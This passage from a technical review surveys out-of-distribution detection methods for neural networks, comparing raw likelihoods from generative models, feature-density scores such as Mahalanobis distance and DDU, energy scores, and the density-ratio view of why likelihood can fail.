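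log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation is high if the proposed codes reconstruct x well, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts a penalty for codes that are unusual under p(z). The bound is tight only if q matches the true distribution of codes given x. Training encourages this match only on ID inputs, so a low score on an unfamiliar input may reflect a loose bound rather than a low density.

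Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Their usual training objective also gives only a bound, but Ding and colleagues use a version that allows a close estimate of the likelihood itself. The model defines a smooth path that connects each input to a point of nearly pure noise. The path follows the probability-flow equation,

dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x).

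Here f and g describe how the noising process shrinks the data and adds noise, and p_t is the density of the data at noise level t. The trained network estimates the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), which points toward less noisy data. The log density at the start of the path is

log p_0(x_0) = log p_1(x_1) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt,

where x_0 is the input, x_1 is the noise at the other end, and p_1 is a known Gaussian. The divergence ∇·v measures how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart, so the integral does the work of a flow's volume term. A numerical solver follows the path, and a randomised estimate replaces the full divergence, which would be slow to compute.

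*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) notes that generative adversarial networks, another family of image generators, have no tractable likelihood. They therefore cannot provide this score.

### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually report likelihoods of images in bits per dimension (BPD), which makes images of different sizes comparable. For an input of D numbers and a natural logarithm,

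BPD = −log p(x) / (D log 2).

Lower bits per dimension (BPD) means a higher likelihood. In the autoregressive example, a probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, or 2 BPD over three values. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10 and measured an average of 3.464 BPD on test images. Multiplying by the 3,072 values in each image gives 10,641 bits per image, and multiplying that by log 2 gives a log-likelihood of about −7,376. An uncompressed image of the same size takes 8 bits per value, or 24,576 bits.

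Small differences in BPD correspond to very large differences in density. An image at 3.36 BPD is about 2³⁰⁷ times as probable as one at 3.46. BPD also depends on the scale of the pixel values. If a program converts values from 0–255 to 0–1 without correcting the density, every figure is 8 bits per dimension too low.

### What maximum likelihood rewards

To train any of these models, one looks for the parameters that give the training data the highest likelihood, or the highest bound. Nalisnick and colleagues show why this brings the model closer to the true distribution p*. With N training examples,

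KL(p* ‖ p_θ) ≈ −(1/N) Σ_n log p_θ(x_n) − H(p*).

The entropy H(p*) doesn't depend on the model, so raising the average log-likelihood lowers the divergence. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximising the likelihood would recover the true density. The objective doesn't give extra weight to any one aspect of the data.

Likelihood gives equal weight to every bit saved in encoding an image, whether it concerns the shape of an animal or the exact green of a blade of grass. Images contain far more information of the second kind, so in practice likelihood favours local detail. In a patch of blue sky, for example, the next pixel is almost certainly a similar blue. Suppose a model learns only that neighbouring values are alike, and this narrows each prediction from 256 equally likely values to 16. Each value then takes 4 bits to encode instead of 8, which saves 12,288 bits over an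 image of 3,072 values.

The class label carries very little information by comparison. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Even if the model already matched the true density, giving it the class of each image would save at most 3.3 bits on average, or about 0.001 BPD. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained was a reduced version of one that had reached 3.35 BPD, and its own BPD was 0.11 higher. That gap amounts to about 340 bits per image, a hundred times the information in the label. An animal's pose and outline also take bits to describe, but a model can still make large gains on colour and texture while learning hardly anything about what the pictures show. Similarly, the sentiment of a film review carries one bit at most, and most of the review's tokens follow from grammar and stock phrases.

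Ding and colleagues find that likelihoods of raw images depend heavily on backgrounds and low-level features such as colour, brightness and texture. Shifting a dog a few pixels to the left, for example, changes most of the pixel values but not what the image means. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly attributes the failure of flows as detectors to their likelihoods depending more on pixel statistics than on content. Such a model can be excellent by the standards of density modelling and still detect semantic shift poorly. Several kinds even assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) still call generative models a natural foundation for OOD detection, but they look for evidence other than the raw likelihood.

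### Raw likelihood on tabular data

The raw likelihood does much better on tables, where each input is a row of values such as blood measurements or payment details. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested it on all 47 tabular data sets in the ADBench benchmark. They used it for anomaly detection, which they treat as equivalent to OOD detection. They trained a simple flow, whose coupling layers shift but do not scale, on half of the normal rows, then scored the other half together with all the anomalies. They compared the result with 13 other detectors over ten runs.

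| Method | Average AUROC | Average rank out of 14 | Ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 85.8% | 3.7 | 6% of data sets |
| DRL (neural network) | 83.6% | 5.0 | 9% |
| ICL (neural network) | 82.1% | 5.7 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 81.7% | 6.1 | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 80.1% | 6.2 | 21% |

Local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours, and isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. Each method used the same configuration on every data set, chosen for its average AUROC across them. With the best settings for each data set, the flow's lead over DRL shrinks from 2.1 points to about one.

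An AUROC below 50% would mean that anomalies tend to receive the higher likelihood. This happened on one of the 47 data sets, yeast, where the flow scored 46.5%. Eight of the other 13 methods also fell below 50% there, and the best reached only 63.2%, so the data set seems hard for all the methods. Kim and colleagues also apply a formal test, under which the likelihood fails only if most rivals beat it and every one of those wins exceeds a set margin. This test is lenient, since the flow passes if even one rival's win is within the margin. The conclusion would hold under a stricter test, because no rival beat the flow by more than 16.6 points on any data set.

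The flow also tolerated some anomalies in its training data, which matters if nobody has checked every row. On three data sets, raising anomalies from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows lowered AUROC by 2 to 4 points.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with images partly to the number of dimensions. Let P be the ID distribution and Q the OOD distribution. For a perfect model, the average log-likelihood of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs is

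KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) − H(P).

The average log-likelihood of ID data minus that of OOD data is negative if the entropy of the ID data exceeds that of the OOD data by more than the divergence, and each extra dimension can add to the deficit. Suppose each feature independently lowers the difference by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With ten features, the average difference is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 3.2, so the AUROC is about 44%. With 3,072 features, the average is −154 but the standard deviation is only 55, so the AUROC drops to 0.3%. Most ADBench data sets have fewer than 100 features.

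To test this, Kim and colleagues compressed images into a smaller number of roughly independent components. For a flow trained on photographs of faces and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 12% with 1,024 components to 47% with 30. That supports the explanation, although the score was still slightly worse than chance. Having many dimensions does not guarantee failure, since the flow scored 87.5% on the widest table in the benchmark, which has 1,555 features.

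Their other explanation is that the columns of a table are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each data set, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for four standard image collections and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables where the flow did not finish in the top two, 82% had a ratio below one half, but this figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to tables of gene activity, which can have tens of thousands of closely related columns.

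They also applied the same flow to features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and texts. It outperformed six competing neural methods on nine of ten data sets. Its AUROC was 95.3% on features of CIFAR-10 images, but only 58.4% on features of house numbers and 50.1% on features of film reviews, which is no better than chance.

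## The case for measuring density in learned features

The density of a photograph's pixels depends mostly on details that a detector should ignore. Feature-density methods still test whether an input is rare among the training data, but they compute density on features from a learned encoder instead of on pixels. A good encoder gives nearly the same features when the dog in a picture moves a few pixels to the left. If the features capture what a picture shows, rare features should indicate unusual content.

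Li and colleagues reject the approach as a whole, but they give one of the better arguments for it. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, from 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, and so rate dogs as more likely to be out-of-distribution. A model meant to detect other animals would do better to represent only the species.

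Which inputs count as rare depends on how the inputs are described. In the earlier example of the flow f(x) = log x, the density is higher at 0.5 than at 1 before the transformation and lower after it. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking inputs by their ID density gives the highest possible AUROC if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space where the density is measured. Their proof extends Bishop's result that a threshold on the ID density is the best rule if novel inputs are spread evenly. They conjecture that some transformation can always spread the OOD data evenly, but their proof doesn't show how to find it.

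### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian per class to the features f(x) of a trained classifier. The mean μ_c of each class is the average feature vector of its training examples. All classes share one covariance matrix S, which records how features vary around their class means:

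S = (1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ.

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. In an example with two features, cats are centred at (0, 0) and dogs at (6, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The table compares two inputs at the same Euclidean distance from the cat mean. The last column assumes that cats and dogs are equally common.

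| Features | Ordinary distance to the cat mean | D² | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2²/2² = 1 | 82% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2²/0.5² = 16 | 99% |

A deviation of 2 is one standard deviation in the first direction and four in the second, so the second input is far more unusual. Up to a constant, the log density under a class's Gaussian is −½ times the squared distance in these units, so the cat density is about 1,800 times higher at the first input than at the second. Softmax confidence is nevertheless higher for the second input, because it is further from the dogs.

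The algebra shows why confidence misses the difference. Writing z for the features, the log density of class c is

−½ zᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + constant.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' theorem turns the densities into label probabilities, but the Mahalanobis score keeps it. The other terms are linear in z, so the label probabilities have the same form as the output of a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues use this equivalence to motivate the Gaussian model, though a softmax layer can also work well on features that are not Gaussian.

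With a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD data, replacing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis score raised the AUROC from 89.9% to 93.9% and lowered FPR95 from 67.5% to 45.5%. Two additions brought the AUROC to 99.1% and FPR95 to 3.6%, so most of the reduction in FPR95 came from them and not from the distance itself. One shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, which separated the two data sets further. The other sums the distances from several layers, using weights that a small classifier learns from validation examples. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, object that the full method needs held-out OOD data, although Lee and colleagues report that tuning on ID data alone also worked.

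Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer, and they take this as support for the Gaussian assumption. The result is limited support for using the score as a detector, because accuracy on test images checks the Gaussians only in regions where familiar images fall, and detection also depends on the regions outside those.

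### Feature collapse

Training encourages a classifier to learn features that separate its classes, but not features that separate the training data from everything else, so the encoder may map very different inputs to the same features. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse, a term from earlier work by Joost van Amersfoort and others. If a classifier of cats and dogs recorded only ear shape and muzzle length, a fox could have exactly the same features as a German shepherd, and no density model of those features, however accurate, could tell the two apart.

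Mukhoti and colleagues used Dirty-MNIST to demonstrate the problem, with pictures of clothing as OOD data. Dirty-MNIST is a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with many added images that could be read as more than one digit. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older types of network, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet trained under a constraint against collapse. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing could be anywhere from low to high.

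Collapse would also explain why Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers often detected OOD images better than the final features. By the earlier layers, the network has had fewer steps in which to discard information that isn't needed to predict the class.

### Training an encoder to preserve distances

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from the question of what a classifier should predict for inputs unlike its training data. Since the training data reveal nothing about the correct labels there, they look for the prediction with the smallest loss in the worst case. For K classes and the usual losses, the answer is

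p(y|x) = p(y|x, ID) P(ID|x) + (1/K) P(OOD|x).

The classifier should weight its trained prediction by the probability that the input is ID, and give the remaining weight to a uniform prediction. If a two-class classifier gives 90% to "cat" but the input has only a 20% chance of being ID, the best prediction is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%. This makes the label probabilities sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, unlike those of an ordinary classifier, but it requires an estimate of how familiar the input is. Liu and colleagues base that estimate on the input's distance to the training data.

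The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes a network in two places. One change is to the last layer, which becomes an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to the training examples. The similarity of two feature vectors h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Far from all training examples, the data barely constrain the logits, so the variance of the logits stays near its initial value of 1. Averaging the softmax over the possible logit values then spreads the predicted probability more evenly across the classes.

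The other change keeps the encoder from collapsing distances before they reach the last layer. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose that g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1. One block then multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α, and n blocks satisfy

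(1 − α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖.

Spectral normalization enforces the limit by shrinking any weight matrix that stretches vectors too much. The guarantee is loose for deep networks. With α = 0.5, ten blocks can change a distance of 1 to anything between 0.001 and 58, so different inputs cannot become identical but can come very close.

Which distance the encoder preserves also matters. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds favour a distance that reflects meaning, because the upper bound limits the response to trivial changes and the lower bound keeps important changes visible. But the proof holds for any distance between inputs, including the distance between pixel values. An encoder that cannot entirely discard pixel differences must keep some trace of brightness and position, which feature density was supposed to leave out.

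SNGP worked well on a chatbot data set with 150 kinds of request, where the OOD inputs were requests the system did not support. The AUROC was 89.7% for an ordinary network, 92.2% with spectral normalization alone, 94.1% with the Gaussian-process layer alone and 96.9% with both. SNGP took 17 milliseconds per request, against 84 for an ensemble of ten networks. In a simple two-dimensional test, ensembles and dropout remained confident about points far from the training data because those points were also far from the boundary between classes. A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance from the boundary and distance from the data as equally important parts of uncertainty.

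### Density for epistemic uncertainty, entropy for aleatoric

Mukhoti and colleagues keep the spectral normalization and drop the Gaussian process. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance for each. The density of a feature vector z is

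q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z|y),

where q(y) is the share of training examples in class y. A low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. The blurred pet should have ordinary features and high entropy, so a detector would accept it as ID while warning that its label is ambiguous. If the density is low, the user should ignore the entropy, because the classifier has no basis for its label probabilities there.

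Feature density fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty in one respect, because adding an unfamiliar input to the training set raises the density around it. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on larger and larger portions of Dirty-MNIST, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same.

DDU uses separate models for feature density and label probabilities because, as Mukhoti and colleagues show, a single mixture of Gaussians generally can't model both well. The mixture can supply label probabilities through Bayes' theorem, but the parameters that give the best label probabilities, by maximising log q(y|z), usually differ from those that best describe the features, by maximising log q(z).

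Feature density worked better than softmax entropy in an experiment on choosing which images to label. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, and in each round the images rated most uncertain were labeled. With feature density, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, it never got above about 50%, because entropy is also high for ambiguous digits, which do little to improve the classifier.

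The next table gives AUROCs for OOD detection by networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU feature density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
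| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

DDU performs about as well as an ensemble but needs only the compute of one network. The constraint on distances may explain only part of this performance, since Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections already make a network sensitive to changes in its input.

Performance was much worse with ImageNet as the training set and ImageNet-O as the OOD set. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they fool a standard classifier. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC was 50.7% for softmax entropy, 55.5% for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble and 59.4% for DDU's feature density. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored 51.7% and the ensemble 56.6%. Feature density was better than the alternatives in the residual networks, but it was still a poor detector.

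### How far the encoder decides the result

The encoder need not come from a classifier of the training classes. Ding and colleagues used pretrained encoders, many of them trained on large image collections, and fitted a diffusion model to the features of the ID data. They computed the log density with the probability-flow equation described earlier, applied to feature vectors instead of pixels. Training the diffusion model took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

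In a small experiment, a diffusion model fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The same kind of model, fitted to features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, gave the house numbers lower likelihoods. At least on this pair of data sets, the error came from modeling pixels rather than from using a diffusion model.

The main experiments used ImageNet as ID data and four OOD sets: OpenImage-O (varied photographs of other objects), Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. Three of the encoders were trained without class labels. MAE, a masked autoencoder, was trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. DINO was trained to give similar features to different crops of the same image, and DINOv2 is a later version trained on 142 million images. The AUROCs of the diffusion model's likelihood were as follows.

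| Encoder | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 58.2% | 89.1% | 41.4% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| DINO | 85.7% | 96.6% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 | 94.1% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

On iNaturalist, the same density method is almost perfect with DINOv2 features and worse than chance with MAE features. MAE's AUROC of 41.4% means that photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals usually received higher densities than ImageNet photographs. Yet MAE features worked well on Textures. One explanation is that MAE is trained to fill in missing patches, which requires detailed information about surfaces but little about the kind of object. Its features may therefore distinguish close-ups of fabric or stone from ImageNet photographs, but not unfamiliar flowers.

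Other detectors depended on the encoder in the same way. Ding and colleagues also tried the distance to the 50th-nearest training example and a score that measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. For each encoder, the average AUROCs of the three methods were within three points of one another, but changing the encoder moved them by more than 25 points.

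MAE and DINO used the same network design, training images and feature length, so the 23-point gap between them must come from how they learned. The further gain with DINOv2 is harder to interpret because its training data also differed. Its 142 million training images may well include pictures much like those in the OOD sets, and an encoder that has seen such pictures could have learned what distinguishes them. In a clear case of this, Li and colleagues found that softmax confidence improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K, when the classifier's pretraining had included the larger collection from which those images came.

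The encoder also has to suit the kind of image. For microscope images of tissue, with healthy tissue as ID and tumours as OOD, the likelihood reached 89.4% with Uni, an encoder trained on such images. With DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, it reached only 61.3%, and the other two methods did no better. Supporters of likelihood scores point out that a hospital can fit the density without expert labels, but it still needs an encoder trained on suitable images.

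When the encoder was a vision transformer trained with class labels, the diffusion model's likelihood averaged 95.18%, or 96.35% if the model also received the predicted class. On the same features, the Mahalanobis score averaged 96.02% and softmax confidence 89.40%. Even with the predicted class, the flexible diffusion model therefore scored only 0.33 points higher than the Mahalanobis method, which fits one Gaussian per class. With three convolutional encoders, an older design, the diffusion model did worse than simpler methods. On ResNet-50d features, for example, it scored 83.2%, against 89.7% for the nearest-neighbour distance. Ding and colleagues suggest that these features, which have 2,048 or more numbers instead of 768 or 1,024, may require a larger density model.

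Järve and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the features of ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, and their results fit this pattern. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 87.3% on near OOD data and 91.7% on far OOD data, a few points below the nearest-neighbour distance. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, its AUROCs were 52.2% and 63.8%. A single Gaussian that ignores correlations between features did better there, with 70.9% and 77.2%, and took less than a minute to fit, compared with almost 19 hours for the diffusion model. The best rival methods scored 83.7% and 93.9%. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes, which is plausible but untested.

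A better density model does not always make a better detector. Ding and colleagues compared diffusion models with different depths, learning rates and training times on DINOv2 features, and found that better density models were better detectors. Li and colleagues found the opposite on ResNet-50 features. They started with the Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This steadily worsened the fit to ImageNet but improved the detection of ImageNet-OOD.

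The two findings are compatible because the likelihood of in-distribution data measures how well a model describes familiar inputs, not which directions separate them from unfamiliar ones. An undertrained diffusion model may fit the data poorly in every direction, so that further training helps. Replacing the covariance changes how much each direction counts, and may happen to give more weight to the directions that matter for ImageNet-OOD.

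### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues turn this dependence on features into an objection, and they divide the errors of feature-based detectors into two main parts.

Part of the detection error arises because the features of ID and OOD inputs overlap. To measure this part, Li and colleagues train an "oracle", a linear classifier that tells the two kinds of input apart using their features. Unlike a real detector, the oracle is trained on OOD data. They attribute its error on new examples, measured as one minus its AUROC, to indistinguishable features, and describe this error as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That goes a little too far, because a non-linear oracle might separate inputs that a linear one cannot, but the linear oracle still gives a reasonable estimate of how much useful information the features contain.

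The clearest example is a small ResNet trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but when Li and colleagues tested it on dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, only cats from vehicles. Three classes is an extreme case, but Li and colleagues also found OOD classes that overlap with training classes in a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

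The other part of the error arises when the features contain the difference, but the score mixes it with unrelated variation. Suppose an encoder produces independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID ones only by a shift of 4 in one feature. That shift adds 16 to the squared distance on average. With ten features, the squared distance of ID inputs has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the AUROC is about 95%. With 768 features, the standard deviation is 39 and the AUROC drops to about 61%. A detector that used only the shifted feature would be almost perfect in both cases.

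To estimate this error, Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD data to find the main directions of variation, kept the number of directions that gave the best result, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score. Across four networks trained on ImageNet, this raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But in one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. Someone who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect therefore can't choose the directions in advance.

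Larger encoders reduce both errors slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve encoders, from ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14. Even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. The best of six practical detectors had a higher error, and choosing the directions with knowledge of the OOD data removed much of the difference.

Supporters of feature density can accept these measurements and still use the method. An oracle error of 5% would still allow an AUROC close to 95%, which is considerably better than most near-OOD results so far. The finding that the useful directions depend on the OOD data is more damaging, because it means that success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on the next. This is a reason to use encoders trained on broad data and to test them on the kinds of unfamiliar input that a particular user is likely to meet.

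### Scores that combine labels and inputs

A classifier's logits seem to offer a density without any additional model. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k),

where z_k is the logit of class k. A high energy marks an input as suspicious. Softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged, while the energy falls by 5. The two are related by

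log max_k p_k = max_k z_k + E(x).

In the paper's example, the classifier assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a house number. Their energies differ more, at −11.19 and −7.11, because the largest logit is about 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.1 for the house number.

Ordinary training doesn't justify reading −E(x) as log p(x), because the classification loss depends only on the label probabilities. Adding any function of x to all the logits changes the energies but not the loss. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes systematically receive larger logits, so logits can also differ for reasons unrelated to the input. The method subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the energy of an ordinary classifier detected OOD images about as well as softmax entropy and worse than feature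 density.

The reading is valid if training also fits the energy to the distribution of the inputs. The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), which Will Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the logits as a model of inputs and labels together:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Summing p(x, y) over the labels gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual softmax. Training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x), so an arbitrary shift of the logits now changes the loss. Because Z involves every possible image, nobody can compute it directly, and training has to draw artificial images from the model instead.

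Another way of training the energy gives it a different meaning. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) describes a loss that pushes the energy of ID images below a limit m_in and the energy of example OOD images above a limit m_out. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution is

−E(x) = P(ID|x) (m_out − m_in) − m_out.

With limits of −20 and −5, an input that is equally likely to be ID or OOD gets an energy of −12.5. The energy is then a rescaled output of a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen OOD examples, which may be useful but is no longer a density of the training data.

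In the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà and colleagues argue for modelling the joint distribution because label uncertainty has an upper limit. The entropy of K classes cannot exceed log K, and disagreement among M ensemble members can add at most log M, or 1.6 nats for five members. A slightly unfamiliar input and a very unfamiliar one may both reach the limit. A density has no such limit, so it could also indicate how far an input is from the training data.

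In their experiment, five CIFAR-10 networks classified a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers, and rejected the most suspicious images first. Ranking by mutual information gave the worst accuracy on the images that remained. Average entropy and softmax confidence did better, and the product p(x) p(y|x) did best. But the product used the true input density, which no real system has, so the experiment shows the value of a perfect p(x) rather than an estimated one. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x) is often too difficult to estimate, and that a low joint score doesn't distinguish a strange input from an ambiguous label.

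On raw images, the two terms of the joint score also differ greatly in scale. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, their log p(x) differs by about 213 nats, whereas a fall in confidence from 99% to 50% changes log p(y|x) by only 0.7 nats. The joint score would rank images almost entirely by p(x) unless one rescales the two terms.

Li and colleagues normalised the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence and added them. On Textures, the sum beat both scores for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. They reached the same conclusion about ViM, a published method that combines logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation. Ding and colleagues found better results for ViM. Averaged over their four OOD sets, it beat both the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence with all six encoders trained on class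 labels, though its lead over the Mahalanobis score was only 0.2 to 4.3 points.

Combining scores helps when they make different mistakes. In the experiment with dogs and cats, the mistakes can't differ much, because the classifier computes its logits from the same features that the Mahalanobis distance uses. If the classifier computes the same features for a dog as for a cat, it also computes the same logits, and no weighting of the two scores can distinguish the two animals. A density fitted to the features of a separately trained encoder could still distinguish them if that encoder had learned to tell dogs from cats.

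## The case that neither score answers the question

All the scores described so far depend only on the input and on models fitted mainly to the training data. But whether an input is OOD also depends on what OOD inputs look like, and Li and colleagues argue that a detector that ignores this measures the wrong quantity. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input x is OOD are

P(OOD|x) / P(ID|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)],

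where p(x) is the density of the ID data. The last factor is the same for every input, so the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). A likelihood score supplies only the denominator, and the label probabilities p(y|x) do not appear at all.

Suppose two images have ID densities of 0.5 and 0.05. If the OOD density is 0.1 at both, the ratios of OOD to ID density are 0.2 and 2, so the second image is more suspicious, which agrees with the likelihood score. If the OOD density is instead 1 at the first image and 0.01 at the second, the ratios are 2 and 0.2, so the first image is more suspicious, even though p(x) has not changed for either image.

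Label uncertainty is even less closely related to the ratio. Many ImageNet images show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images. Uncertainty separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to epistemic uncertainty. They argue that unlimited ID data would determine the model's parameters, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Laplace approximation for a linear layer that classified fixed features as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single classifier. The argument is strongest for a simple model like this one, whose parameters the data can determine. A flexible network could fit unlimited ID data in many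 ways that differ on other inputs, so ensemble members might still disagree about OOD inputs.

### The assumption behind a likelihood score

A likelihood score is optimal if p(x|OOD) is constant, as Smyth assumed for unknown antenna faults. For images, this means assuming that OOD inputs look like random noise, because almost all combinations of pixel values do. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that the true density ranks images in the same order as an ideal classifier that separates ID images from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to separate cats from airplanes, since neither looks like noise.

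The assumption also depends on the coordinates, because data spread evenly in one set of coordinates are usually uneven in another. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show how much this matters in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. In one dimension, let F be the cumulative distribution function of the ID data, so F(x) is the share of ID inputs below x. If we replace every input x with u = F(x), the density of u is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere, because the change-of-variables formula divides the old density p(x) by the slope of F at x, which is also p(x).

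For example, suppose the ID data follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2,1).

| Input | ID density | OOD density | OOD density / ID density |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.135 |
| x = 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 54.6 |
| u = F(0) = 0.5 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| u = F(3) = 0.9987 | 1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

In the original coordinates, the ID density is 90 times higher at 0 than at 3, so a likelihood score flags the 3. In the new coordinates, both points have a density of 1, so the score can't rank them. The transformation loses no information, since u determines x. The ratio in the last column stays the same because the transformation divides both densities by the same slope.

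Le Lan and Dinh prove that a similar transformation exists for data with many features, and that others can put the inputs in almost any order. Even if an encoder discards an irrelevant influence such as brightness, stretching some regions of the feature space more than others can still reorder the feature densities. Only a transformation that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, such as a linear rescaling, is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

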